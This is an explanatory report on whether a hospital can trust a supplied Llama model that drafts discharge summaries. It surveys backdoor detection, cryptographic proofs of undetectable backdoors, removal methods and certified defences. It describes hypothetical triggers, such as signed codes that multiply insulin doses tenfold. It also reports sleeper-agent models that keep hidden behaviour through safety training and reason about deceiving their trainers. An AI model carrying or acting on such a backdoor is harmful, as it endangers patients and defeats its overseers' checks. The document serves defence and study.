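OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra relies heavily on monitoring. OpenAI monitors all outside use in which the model operates tools, but reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This difficulty makes evidence from activations more valuable. Outsiders will find that evidence hard to check, however, because the developer has the weights, chooses the tools and decides which examples to publish. Anthropic looks for themes that recur across many descriptions and tries to confirm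 them by other methods before relying on them.

### What the hospital could put in its claim

Internal evidence adds little to the error claim, since no probe or feature measures how often the model gets a dose wrong. It becomes useful once the pharmacists find an error. If the model wrongly halves a dose in notes from the kidney ward, an assessor can weaken the activations that represent the ward's heading and see whether the model then gives the right dose. If it does, the hospital knows which other notes to test, and the supplier knows what to look for in its training letters.

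For the backdoor claim, finding a fault is much stronger evidence than finding nothing. If an assessor finds a phrase that reliably produces wrong doses, the claim is false, whatever tool suggested the phrase. If the assessor finds nothing, the value of that result depends on how often the same methods find faults known to be there. The average success rate on AuditBench's hardest models was 22.2 percent. Suppose 1 in 1,000 supplied models has a hidden fault that is this hard to find, and the audit never raises a false alarm. A clean audit then lowers the risk only to about 1 in 1,300. At 58 percent, the best tool's overall rate, the risk would fall to about 1 in 2,400.

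The hospital could therefore report that named assessors searched the model for a stated number of hours with stated tools and found no cause of wrong doses. It could add that they found, say, seven of the ten dose backdoors that somebody had planted in other copies. It could not report that the model has no backdoor, or that every trigger's success rate is below 1 percent. The assessors would have examined activations only from the inputs they tried, and the claim that there is no backdoor also covers the inputs they didn't try.

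## Backdoors that no inspection can find

If an assessor who has the weights finds no backdoor, better tools may never be able to tell the hospital whether one exists. Cryptographers have proved that for some kinds of model, no practical tool can settle this unless it can also solve problems whose difficulty keeps communication secure. But the proofs cover fewer models than people sometimes suppose, and none applies to an assessor who has the weights of an ordinary language model.

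### What "undetectable" means

Picture two suppliers, one honest and one dishonest, who train models for the same job. Somebody picks a supplier at random and gives its model to a detector, which is any program that answers "backdoored" or "clean". The detector's advantage is

advantage = | Pr("backdoored" if the supplier is dishonest) − Pr("backdoored" if the supplier is honest) |

A perfect detector has an advantage of 1, and one that guesses at random has an advantage of 0. The two suppliers' models are computationally indistinguishable if every detector that runs in feasible time has a negligible advantage.

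"Feasible" and "negligible" are defined in terms of a security parameter n, such as the length of a secret key. A feasible running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. A negligible advantage eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n² and 1 over any other fixed power of n as n grows. A detector could try every key, but for a 128-bit key this would take about 10¹⁹ years at a trillion keys a second. The file may therefore contain evidence of a backdoor that no feasible detector can find, much as an encrypted message contains a meaning that no one can feasibly recover without the key.

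These proofs depend on assumptions, the mildest of which is that one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers seems to be one. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most of modern cryptography would fail without them.

### Hiding a backdoor from someone who can only query

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a company to train a loan-approval program. The company wants to sell guaranteed approvals by telling customers which small details of their applications to change, such as the last digits of the loan amount.

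It can do this with a digital signature scheme, which has two keys. Whoever holds the secret key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone with the public key can check it. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message. The company treats each application as three parts: the substance w, one digit y for the decision the customer wants, and a string σ made up of details that hardly matter. It then delivers a program that works like this:

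- if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), the decision is y
- otherwise, the decision is the one the original model would give

A detector that can only query the program would have to forge a valid signature to find any difference from the original. The program is also as accurate as the original on ordinary applications, which practically never contain a valid signature by chance. The construction works for any classifier if one-way functions exist.

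Each triggered application carries its own signature, so a bank that caught one would not learn how to make another. The signatures also defeat trigger inversion. Goldwasser and colleagues show that even someone with the full program cannot feasibly find an input on which it differs from the original. But that person might still detect the backdoor without finding a trigger, by noticing that the program contains a signature checker, which a loan model does not need.

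Software could run the same check on the input to a model that writes letters. Suppose the supplier ran the hospital's model on its own servers, and an accomplice could get a code of about a hundred characters into a patient's notes. If the code were a valid signature of the patient's name and date of birth, the software could multiply the insulin dose by ten. The attack would succeed every time, and no feasible number of test summaries would reveal it.

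### Hiding a backdoor from someone who has the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues also hid backdoors from detectors with white-box access, but only in networks with one hidden layer. In their main example, each hidden unit multiplies the input x by a list of random weights g, adds a random offset b and computes

cos(2π(g·x + b))

Training leaves these random numbers alone and only sets how much each unit counts towards a yes or a no.

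A dishonest trainer draws the lists g so that, for one secret list k, the product g·k is always close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to the input then turns every angle by about half a turn, which changes the sign of every unit and so flips the answer. For instance, a unit whose value was cos(2π × 0.1), or 0.81, changes to cos(2π × 0.6), or −0.81. A detector would have to solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) to tell these lists from ordinary random ones, and cryptographers use those same problems to build encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

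The trainer tampers only with the random numbers, so a customer could supply the training data, check that the trainer followed the agreed procedure exactly, and still receive a model with a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept, and leave open whether the backdoor would survive if every layer were trained, as developers of modern networks usually do.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box hiding to any network, assuming that honest developers obfuscate their models before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program to hide how it works without changing its behaviour. The method requires a kind of obfuscation which guarantees that if two programs have the same size and behaviour, their obfuscated versions are computationally indistinguishable.

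Their proof uses a generator that stretches a short secret into a longer string that looks random. Suppose the secret has 128 bits and the string has 256. The backdoored program contains the string, and the backdoor opens only for an input that contains the secret. If the string is instead truly random, it almost certainly doesn't come from any secret, because at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings do. No input can then open the backdoor, and the program behaves exactly like the honest one. Obfuscation hides the difference between this program and the honest one. A detector also can't tell the random string from the generated one, so it can't tell the backdoored program from the honest one.

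For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues put an honest and a malicious model inside one program, and a code hidden in the prompt, perhaps as a pattern of deliberate typing errors, switches between them. They assume that a suitable way of hiding the code exists but do not build one.

They describe their constructions as "purely theoretical". Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, agree that this kind of obfuscation is far too inefficient for practical use, and add that even the honest models would have to contain obfuscated circuits. The hospital expects an ordinary Llama file, so it could refuse an obfuscated one for that reason alone.

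### When even unlimited time does not help

The results so far leave open whether a detector with unlimited time could succeed. In July 2026 Bogdanov and colleagues closed most of that gap for a class of deep networks, without using obfuscation. In these networks, the backdoored weights follow almost the same probability distribution as honest ones, so no detector of any speed can reliably tell them apart. The network has to meet three constraints:

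1. The first layer multiplies the input by a grid of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, which training never changes. It turns n input numbers into a much smaller number, m.
2. The remaining layers roughly preserve distances. A small change in what they receive cannot cause a very large change in the output, and a large change cannot cause a very small one.
3. The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel brightness from 0 to 255.

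The attacker picks a secret list z in which every entry is 1 or −1, then draws the rows of the grid at random from those whose product with z is almost zero. Suppose z is (1, −1, 1) and one row is (0.7, 1.2, 0.5). Their product is 0.7 − 1.2 + 0.5 = 0. The input (3, 5, 2) gives 9.1 with this row, and so does (4, 4, 3), which is the same input with z added. In a real network, the attacker can add z to any input and the first layer's output will barely change. By the second constraint, the output of the rest of the network will barely change either.

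This backdoor makes distant inputs yield nearly equal outputs. It doesn't let the attacker choose the output, so it couldn't be used to make a model write a tenfold dose, but it could fool a program that finds matching pictures by comparing a network's outputs. Bogdanov and colleagues tried it on photographs of clothes. The output for a visibly altered picture of an ankle boot was much closer to the output for the original picture than the output for another boot was.

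A detector's advantage is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. If the first layer turns a million numbers (n) into 100 (m), that is about 0.01, so the best detector would be right about 50.5 percent of the time when half the networks are backdoored. Some advantage remains because the squares of the backdoored weights add up to slightly less on average than those of clean weights. In the clothes network, which turns 784 numbers into 256, the bound is about 0.57, so the theorem guarantees little concealment there. Bogdanov and colleagues have not yet worked out exact figures for networks of practical size.

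They also measured how much knowing the secret helps. With 100 inputs and a first layer of 10 outputs, the planted list gave a product of length 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three search algorithms got no lower than 0.03. The statistical guarantee does not cover a backdoor that strong, though they think it plausible that only infeasibly slow tests could detect it.

An honest network of this kind almost certainly has lists like z too, at the strength the theorem covers. The dishonest trainer has the advantage of knowing one, which nobody else can feasibly find. A detector with unlimited time could find such a list, but it would also find one in the honest network. So even a complete understanding of the weights wouldn't show whether somebody knows such a list.

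This also improves on the earlier cosine network. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that in that network, someone without the secret can efficiently find altered inputs that work better than those made with the backdoor.

### When a defence is possible

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask an easier question. Their defender doesn't have to judge a whole model, only whether one particular input is a trigger, at the moment it arrives. They study functions that answer yes or no, and define the problem as a game:

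1. The attacker chooses how ordinary inputs are distributed and picks an original function f from an agreed class.
2. Chance picks the trigger from the ordinary inputs.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on the trigger, but may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives, with equal probability, either f with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and must say which.

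Their main theorem concerns a defender with unlimited computing time. The highest probability of winning that the defender can guarantee is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC × ε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". VC, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Rules of the form "flag any dose above some limit" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule can flag the smaller of two doses and pass the larger. The defender's chance of winning approaches certainty exactly when ε is much smaller than 1/VC.

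The defender's winning strategy is to relearn the function from its own answers. Suppose VC is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one answer in a million. The defender collects a sample of the suspect function's answers to about 200,000 random inputs and uses it to predict the function's answer to the suspicious input. At most one in five of these samples contains an answer that the backdoor changed. The defender repeats this with many fresh samples and raises the alarm if the majority prediction differs from the function's actual answer. In this example, the defender wins at least about 98.5 percent of the time.

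This is little comfort for a large model. The VC dimension of a neural network generally grows with the number of weights, so with billions of weights, a backdoor would have to affect far fewer than one input in a billion before any defense could be guaranteed to beat guessing. The backdoor that responds to a single patient affects one summary in 200,000. At that rate, no strategy could guarantee doing better than guessing against every attack on such a flexible class of models, although some might still work against particular attacks.

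The general strategy can also take exponentially long. Christiano and colleagues show that a fast defence exists for any class of functions that a fast method can learn from examples. But if one-way functions and efficient obfuscation exist, there is no fast defence for circuits in general, meaning arbitrary programs of manageable size built from logic gates.

Christiano and colleagues did find a very fast defence for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. When all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to count the questions. A random input has at most a 1 in 2⁴⁰ chance of reaching any particular answer that lies 40 questions deep, so in a tree with a thousand answers, an input that reaches an answer that deep is suspicious. This defence looks at how the function reached its answer instead of relearning the function. They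 hope for similar defences in other models but have few examples.

All these positive results assume that the attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger. If the attacker could choose the trigger freely, nothing would distinguish the original function from the backdoored one, and defence would be impossible. The assumption is fairly reasonable for an attacker who wants to harm one particular patient, but much less so for one who can pick any ward code that suits the attack.

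### What follows for today's transformers

Today's language models are transformers. The result about queries applies to any classifier, including a transformer that reads a patient's notes and answers whether the patient has an allergy. If one-way functions exist, no record of a model's answers can rule out a backdoor planted by whoever controls the software. The white-box results also rule out a detector that works on every neural network.

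Nobody has proved that a backdoor can hide in the weights of an ordinary trained language model from every feasible detector. Bogdanov and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover Llama, because Llama starts with a learned table of numbers for its tokens, not a frozen random grid. The closest result is for image classifiers. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in several classifiers, including a small Vision Transformer. The attack on that model succeeded 99.6 percent of the time on one set of images. They altered only the fully connected layers that turn the features into a label, not the transformer layers.

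Their proof also uses an unusual baseline, the original model with random noise added. It shows that this model is computationally indistinguishable from the backdoored model, whose altered weights have similar noise added. A buyer with the original file could therefore see that somebody had changed the weights and ask why. On that set of images, ordinary accuracy also fell by between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points, which a buyer might notice. The three published detectors they tried still did badly, with an average advantage of 0.12.

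They needed this baseline because nobody can describe mathematically which weights honest training tends to produce. Without such a description, it is hard to prove that backdoored weights look like honest ones. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) reports a backdoor for modern image networks that withstood the weight-based defences tried against it, but gives the lack of such a description as the reason it has no full proof. Researchers may close this gap, or they may find that ordinary training leaves too much structure for a backdoor to hide in, but there is currently no proof either way.

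Scanners are still useful despite the theorems, which concern an attacker who controls how the model is made and knows enough cryptography to exploit that control. An outsider who slips poisoned letters into the supplier's data cannot choose the weights, and Microsoft's scanner found most of the backdoors that researchers had planted by ordinary fine-tuning.

White-box access gives the hospital no general guarantee against a dishonest supplier, because a skilled enough supplier might use a backdoor method that no scanner, probe or reading of the weights can detect. A clean inspection is therefore evidence that the model has no backdoor only if the supplier lacks such a method, and the hospital can't tell from the file whether the supplier has one.

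Evidence about how a model was made can sometimes show whether it has a backdoor when inspecting the weights can't. In the circuits that Christiano and colleagues prove indefensible, anyone with the secret key used to build them could easily spot the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues show that an honest dataset and procedure are not enough if the supplier chose the random numbers, so the evidence has to cover those too. A hospital that distrusts its supplier needs that evidence from someone else, or a way to remove or block a backdoor without finding it first.

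## Removing hidden behaviour and checking where a model came from

A hospital that cannot tell whether its model has a backdoor can still try to remove one, most obviously by training the model further on letters the hospital trusts. If those letters don't contain the trigger, the training doesn't directly discourage the planted behaviour, although the behaviour may still fade as the weights change for other reasons.

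### What further training leaves behind

In "Sleeper Agents", Hubinger and colleagues found that none of three kinds of safety training reliably removed the backdoors from their models. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates good answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour, then train the model to behave well on them. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason in writing about deceiving their trainers, even when the final model no longer wrote out that reasoning.

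Adversarial training sometimes made the backdoor harder to find. For example, a backdoor might respond to the ward code "K7-Delta" and, less reliably, to "K7-Gamma". If testers find "K7-Gamma" and train the model to ignore it, the model can learn to tell the two codes apart. The real trigger then still works, but testers can no longer detect the backdoor by trying similar phrases. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that further training on behaviour does not reliably remove a backdoor a model has learned. It adds that Hubinger's experiments give no estimate of how many released models have backdoors.

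On a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, the effect of further training depended heavily on the trigger. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, planted backdoors that made the model answer harmful requests, then fine-tuned it to refuse such requests. Attack success fell from 78 to 24 percent when the trigger was a sentence pattern, from 84 to 58 percent when it was a random string, and only from 93 to 88 percent when it was Shakespearean style.

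Even training on clean examples that contain the trigger may not remove the hidden behaviour. Wen and colleagues tested this on triggers based on text length by adding correctly labelled texts of the triggering length to the poisoned training data. With 100 such texts, a trigger that needed an exact length still worked 78 percent of the time, and one that needed only a minimum length worked 95 percent of the time.

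Souly and colleagues left open whether a backdoor from the original training data would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Zeng and colleagues cite 2026 work by Xinyan Hu and others in which such backdoors survived later training on clean data and made agents run an attacker's commands. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes an attack with a training stage meant to help the backdoor survive later training, and tests it in a setting where the attacker never sees the developer's data.

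### Methods built for removal

Iwahana and colleagues' own method plants a second backdoor and then removes it. They first used 200 examples to train the model to answer harmful requests containing the word "BadMagic", then trained it to refuse those requests. This also removed most of the effect of the original backdoor, even though they had not used its trigger. They attribute this to backdoors with the same aim changing the model's activations in similar ways. In the middle and later layers, the changes caused by two triggers of the same type had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1, where 1 means the same direction, compared with 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types.

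They compared the method with five others on Llama-3.1-8B. The first three columns of figures show attack success in percent. The last shows the quality of ordinary answers, out of 10, for the model with the random-string trigger.

| Method | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence pattern | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 93 | 78 | 5.30 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 58 | 88 | 24 | 5.40 |
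| Pruning: set the smaller half of the weights added in fine-tuning to zero | 75 | 92 | 71 | 5.49 |
| Quantization: round the weights to 4 bits | 83 | 88 | 69 | 5.12 |
| CROW: train activations to change more smoothly between layers | 76 | 91 | 77 | 5.16 |
| BEEAR: latent adversarial training | 8 | 59 | 16 | 1.59 |
| Dummy backdoor | 1 | 7 | 2 | 5.44 |

Latent adversarial training looks for a change to the model's activations that brings out the bad behaviour, instead of looking for a prompt that does. It then trains the model to behave well despite that change. Here it removed most of the random-string backdoor but ruined the model.

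The TrojAI programme scored removal by a measure it called fidelity:

fidelity = share of attack success removed × share of normal performance kept

If we use the quality score to measure normal performance, BEEAR gets 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.27 on the random-string backdoor. Fine-tuning on refusals gets 0.32, although the backdoor still works more than half the time. The hospital should therefore look at the two scores separately, since multiplying them can hide a failure in either.

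The dummy backdoor's 1 percent success rate comes from one success in 99 triggered requests, so the true rate could be nearly 5 percent. The hospital's backdoor claim allows at most 1 percent.

A bigger limitation is that the defender has to guess what the attacker wanted. When the dummy backdoor made the model insult users, removing it did not reliably remove a backdoor that made it answer harmful requests. The hospital could plant a dummy that multiplies doses by ten, but training it away might not affect a backdoor that leaves out allergies. Nobody has published a test on doses, and Iwahana and colleagues did not test the method against attackers who know about it.

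*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results without assuming that the defender knows what the backdoor is meant to do. The researchers worked with Qwen3-8B agents, using backdoors that made them take actions such as transferring money or deleting files. Planting a second backdoor was enough to erase the first in about 56 percent of 115 experiments. In some of the others, the old trigger began to set off the new backdoor's action. After the researchers trained the second backdoor away, the first worked less than 5 percent of the time in 35 of 40 cases. However, all the backdoors made the agent write a phrase before acting, showing that it had recognised the trigger. The two planted backdoors may therefore have resembled each other more than an unknown attacker's backdoor would resemble one planted by a defender.

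An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors at once. When a model had two to four, adding another erased only about 36 percent of them. Huang and colleagues also found traces of the original trigger in the middle-layer activations of a cleaned agent that behaved normally. It is not known whether later training could reconnect those traces to the harmful action.

In *BackFlush*, Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) also add something to the model and then make the model forget it. They report that attacks succeed about 1 percent of the time afterwards, and say that the defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the attacker's aim. They tested backdoors planted by fine-tuning, but not attacks like Lazarus that alter neurons.

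Pruning works much better when it targets particular neurons. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, search for words that act like the trigger, find the neurons that produce this effect, and disable them. Across six models, they changed 0.1 percent of the neurons, cut attack success by more than 95 percent and kept about 97 percent of normal performance. If a backdoor worked 80 percent of the time, a 95 percent cut would leave it working 4 percent of the time. The method relies on substitute triggers, which worked in the models Li and colleagues studied, but similar phrases mostly failed in the version of Llama that Souly and colleagues poisoned.

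Reese and colleagues describe two further approaches from TrojAI. Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher on clean inputs, so the student has no chance to learn the response to the trigger. One version needed only 5 percent of the clean training data. Selective amnesia trains a classifier on random labels until it forgets both its proper task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the proper task with a small clean sample. This is practical for a classifier, but a hospital's own letters would probably not be enough to teach a language model to write again.

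Removal methods can also damage a clean model. In a TrojAI test on image classifiers, a simple pruning method reduced the accuracy of models that had no backdoor to 51 percent. Most downloaded models are probably clean, so the hospital would have to weigh this damage against any benefit. It would also have to start its dose tests again.

TrojAI ultimately concluded that completely removing backdoors is still an unsolved problem. Its methods can reduce the threat, but none guarantees that a treated model is free of backdoors.

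### Correcting answers without finding the backdoor

Shafi Goldwasser helped prove that backdoors can be undetectable. She and three colleagues later showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that, for some simple functions, a user can be guaranteed the right answer from a backdoored model without learning where the backdoor is.

Take a program that should multiply a number by 7 and give the remainder after division by 101. For the input 20, the right answer is 39, but an attacker has changed it to 90. A user who wants the answer for 20 can avoid asking for it:

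1. Pick a random number from 0 to 100, such as 50.
2. Ask the program about 20 + 50 = 70, and about 50. It answers 86 and 47.
3. Subtract to get 86 − 47 = 39.

This works because 7 × 70 − 7 × 50 = 7 × 20. (The user subtracts 101 if a sum passes 100 and adds 101 if a difference is negative.) Only two of the 101 random numbers, 0 and 20, would make the user ask about the altered input. Doing this three times and taking the majority answer cuts the risk of error from 2 percent to about 0.12 percent. The user doesn't need to know that 20 is the trigger, or even that the program multiplies by 7, only that the right answers follow a rule of this form and that the program gets nearly all of them right.

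The guarantee depends on the structure of the right answers, not on the model's internals. Goldwasser and colleagues prove it for answers close to a linear function, as here, or to a polynomial. In the polynomial case, the user queries the model at more points and fits a curve through the answers. They also cover "Fourier-heavy" functions, which consist largely of a few strong wave-like patterns. For these functions, the defender can use the model's answers to build a clean replacement for the whole model.

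Discharge summaries have no known structure of this kind. Nobody can subtract one patient's summary from another's and get the right summary for a third. Ordinary code can calculate any part of a summary that does follow such a rule, such as the weekly total of a daily dose.

### Signatures and training records

The hospital can also reduce the chance that the model has a backdoor by checking who made the file and how. Google (2025) recommends cryptographic signing, so that users can verify where a model came from and that nobody has tampered with it. The supplier computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one weight changes, and signs it. The hospital computes the hash of the file it received and compares it with the signed one. If the two differ, the file is not the one the supplier signed.

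A signed record can also list the model's earlier versions and each round of fine-tuning. But as Zeng and colleagues point out, a signature shows who signed a file and whether it has changed since, not whether it is safe. A supplier can sign a model that has a backdoor, whether or not they know about it. The hospital also has to keep checking the hash after delivery, because somebody could alter the file on the hospital's computers.

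Records of the training data are most useful if the supplier hands over the data too. A poisoned letter has to show the model the wrong behaviour, so the hospital can look for that behaviour without knowing the trigger. If the supplier provides each training letter with the notes it was based on, a program can compare the doses in all 100,000 pairs. Pharmacists can then read the mismatches, which should include most of the letters poisoned to teach wrong doses.

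Clean letters don't show what else the supplier did to the model, so the hospital can also have someone else repeat the fine-tuning from Meta's original file, with random numbers the supplier did not choose. Fine-tuning a model of 8 billion weights on 100 million tokens takes about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations, or under four hours on one chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The result may not match the supplier's file exactly, since different hardware can round numbers differently, but the hospital can use the new model instead. Repeating Meta's original training would take the same chip more than 50 years, and the hospital doesn't have the training data.

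### Comparing the model with its base

If the supplier won't allow that, the hospital can still compare the delivered weights with those of the declared base model, in this case Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Microsoft's November 2026 guidance, which followed its work on Lazarus, recommends doing this before deployment and after every update. Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft told Help Net Security that detecting altered neurons reliably requires the original weights.

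Ordinary fine-tuning makes small changes to many weights, while an attack like Lazarus changes a few neurons a lot. An assessor can subtract the original model's weights from the supplied model's and rank Llama's roughly 459,000 neurons by how much each has changed. If most have changed by 1 or 2 percent but seven in the last layer have changed by 60 percent, the assessor has reason to ask the supplier why.

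Results are weaker without the base model. Zeng and colleagues gave AI agents 114 altered models and 103 unaltered ones to inspect. GPT-6 Astra identified 73 percent of the altered models but reached no decision on 99 percent of the unaltered ones. Claude Opus 5.5 cleared 93 percent of the unaltered models, but it also cleared 41 percent of the altered ones. A detector based on measurements of the last layer did better. It caught 32 of 35 altered models and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 unaltered ones. At these error rates, however, if 1 model in 1,000 were altered, more than 99 percent of the models it flagged would be unaltered.

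The detector was trained and tested on the same family of edits. Kevin Kirkwood of Exabeam objected in ITPro that catching experimental edits doesn't show that a scanner would catch an attacker who designs around it. The same objection applies to comparing a model with its base model, because an attacker might spread the change over more neurons. Fine-tuning on poisoned letters also changes the weights broadly, so the comparison would probably not distinguish it from fine-tuning on honest ones.

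### What to demand from the supplier

The hospital should ask for these before it signs the contract:

1. The exact name and hash of the base model, which the hospital checks against Meta's own copy. Otherwise the supplier could declare a base that somebody had already altered.
2. A signed file of the delivered weights, with a signed list of every change since the base, including any rounding or merging with other models.
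3. The training letters with their source notes, the training code and settings, and permission for someone else to repeat the fine-tuning.
4. A comparison with the base, an explanation of any neurons that moved unusually far, and a new comparison with every update.
5. The method and results of any attempt to remove backdoors, including attack success before and after, and the number of triggered inputs behind each figure.

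These checks don't help much if the fault lies with the original developer. Suppose someone at Meta planted a backdoor in Llama, or Meta trained it on web pages that an attacker had poisoned. Meta's copy would still have the right hash. Comparing a fine-tuned model with the base model would show nothing unusual, because both would contain the backdoor. An independent company that repeated the fine-tuning would start from the same faulty weights.

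The hospital could choose a base model whose developer publishes the training data, as the Allen Institute for AI does for its Olmo models. Outsiders who suspect a particular phrase can then search the data for it. But nobody can read trillions of tokens to find 250 poisoned documents, and published data doesn't prove that the developer used only that data or didn't change the weights after training.

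## Guarantees and guards that do not depend on the internals

If a hospital can't rule out a backdoor in Llama itself, it can look for protection that would work even if there is one. Some of this protection comes from certificates, which are mathematical guarantees about a model's output that hold under stated assumptions, however the model works inside. The rest comes from guards, meaning the rules, permissions, people and programs outside the model that stop a bad output from doing harm.

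### Hiding most of the words

Certificates are easiest to follow for a smaller task than writing letters, such as reading a 50-word nursing note and answering whether the patient has a drug allergy. Randomised smoothing replaces the model's single answer with a vote. Software makes many copies of the note and hides all but five randomly chosen words in each. The model answers for every copy, and the majority answer becomes the final one.

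Replacing one word of the note can affect only the copies that show that word, which are five in 50, or 10 percent. At worst, the model's answer changes on all of those copies, and the winning answer loses ten percentage points of the vote. If it had more than 60 percent, it still wins. This is true of any model, including one with a backdoor whose trigger is the new word.

If the note has n words and each copy shows s of them, the share of copies that show at least one of d replaced words is

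Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. With 50 words, five shown and one replaced, the fraction is 45/50, so Δ is 0.1. When there are two possible answers, the winner is safe if its vote share minus Δ is above one half. With more than two, its lead over every rival has to exceed 2Δ.

| Words replaced | Copies that show at least one | Vote share the winner must exceed |
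|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 19.2% | 69.2% |
| 4 | 35.3% | 85.3% |
| 6 | 48.7% | 98.7% |
| 7 | 54.6% | not possible |

There are about 2.1 million ways to choose five words from 50, so in practice the software tries a random sample of them and allows for sampling error. If 650 of 1,000 copies agree, the true share is very probably above 60 percent, but if only 610 agree, it may not be.

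The hospital sees the note only as it arrives, when it may already contain the trigger. The certificate still helps. If replacing any one word in the altered note cannot change the vote, the original note, which differs by one word, would have received the same answer. That answer can still be wrong, since the certificate covers only whether the replaced word changed it.

The calculation also assumes the attacker replaces words and doesn't add any. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version for inserted text, which deletes random tokens instead of hiding them. A backdoor that responds to the length of the notes would defeat simple masking, because a copy with 45 hidden words is as long as the original.

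### What smoothing costs

The model has to answer from a tenth of the words, which is enough for some tasks. *MaskPure* (2024) gives results for an earlier masking method on a program that sorts news stories by topic. With 40 percent of the words hidden, the program was right 96.2 percent of the time, and the median certificate covered one changed word. With 90 percent hidden, it was right 91.1 percent of the time, and the median certificate covered five.

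In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) applied smoothing to ChatGPT-3.5, which they could only query. They made 1,000 altered copies of each text, filling the hidden positions with words of similar meaning. Their certificates covered an average of 1.6 changed words for film reviews, 3.5 for news stories and 1.2 for school mathematics problems. These figures apply to a shortened text containing the words a language model picked as most informative, and an attacker might be able to influence that choice. In their tests, two standard attack programs still succeeded 27 to 41 percent of the time against an open model protected in this way.

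Smoothing is a bad fit for discharge summaries. If a doctor writes "weekly" instead of "daily" beside methotrexate, that one word should change the summary. A method that guarantees no single word can change the answer would also stop the model from responding to "weekly". In the 50-word example, nine in ten copies would not show the word.

A vote also needs a short list of possible answers, and 1,000 drafts of a letter would probably all be different. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, deal with this by having another program sort each output into a category. Their guarantee then depends on a limit on that program's error rate. The hospital could use this method to certify the answer to "Does this draft mention a penicillin allergy?", but not the whole draft.

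Smoothing can also be applied during fine-tuning. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes a defence against text backdoors that adds random noise to both the fine-tuning data and the input, then has several fine-tuned models vote.

### Splitting up the training data

Partition voting protects against poisoned training data without adding noise. The developer divides the documents into, say, 1,000 shares, trains a separate model on each share and lets the models vote. Each document is in only one share, so a poisoned document can affect only one model. Suppose 700 models vote for the right dose and 300 for another. Each model that the attacker corrupts can take one vote from the leader and give it to the rival, which narrows the gap by two. If V₁ and V₂ are the two largest vote counts, the result withstands k poisoned documents when

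V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1

Here the gap is 400, so k is 199, and a 200th poisoned document could produce a tie. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor during pretraining. To withstand that many, the vote would have to be at least 751 to 249.

The certificate is conservative because it assumes that a single poisoned document gives the attacker full control of a model. One such document would probably have little effect on most models. But the assumption lets the hospital rely on the guarantee without knowing how models learn from poisoned documents.

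Partition voting is impractical for large models. Training 1,000 models on separate shares of the text takes about as much arithmetic as training one model of the same size on all of it, but each model gets only a thousandth of the text. For Llama-3.1-8B, that means 15 billion tokens instead of 15 trillion, or about two per weight, and models trained on so little would write much worse. Giving each model as much text as Meta used would take a thousand times the text and computing. Either way, all 1,000 models would have to run for every token of every summary, and their weights would fill about 16 terabytes.

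*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) also identifies the number of models as an obstacle. It gets stronger guarantees from far fewer shares by using information about each model's workings. Its exact method covers attackers who change only the labels in the training data and applies to very wide networks that sort inputs into categories, so it doesn't yet help with a model that writes letters.

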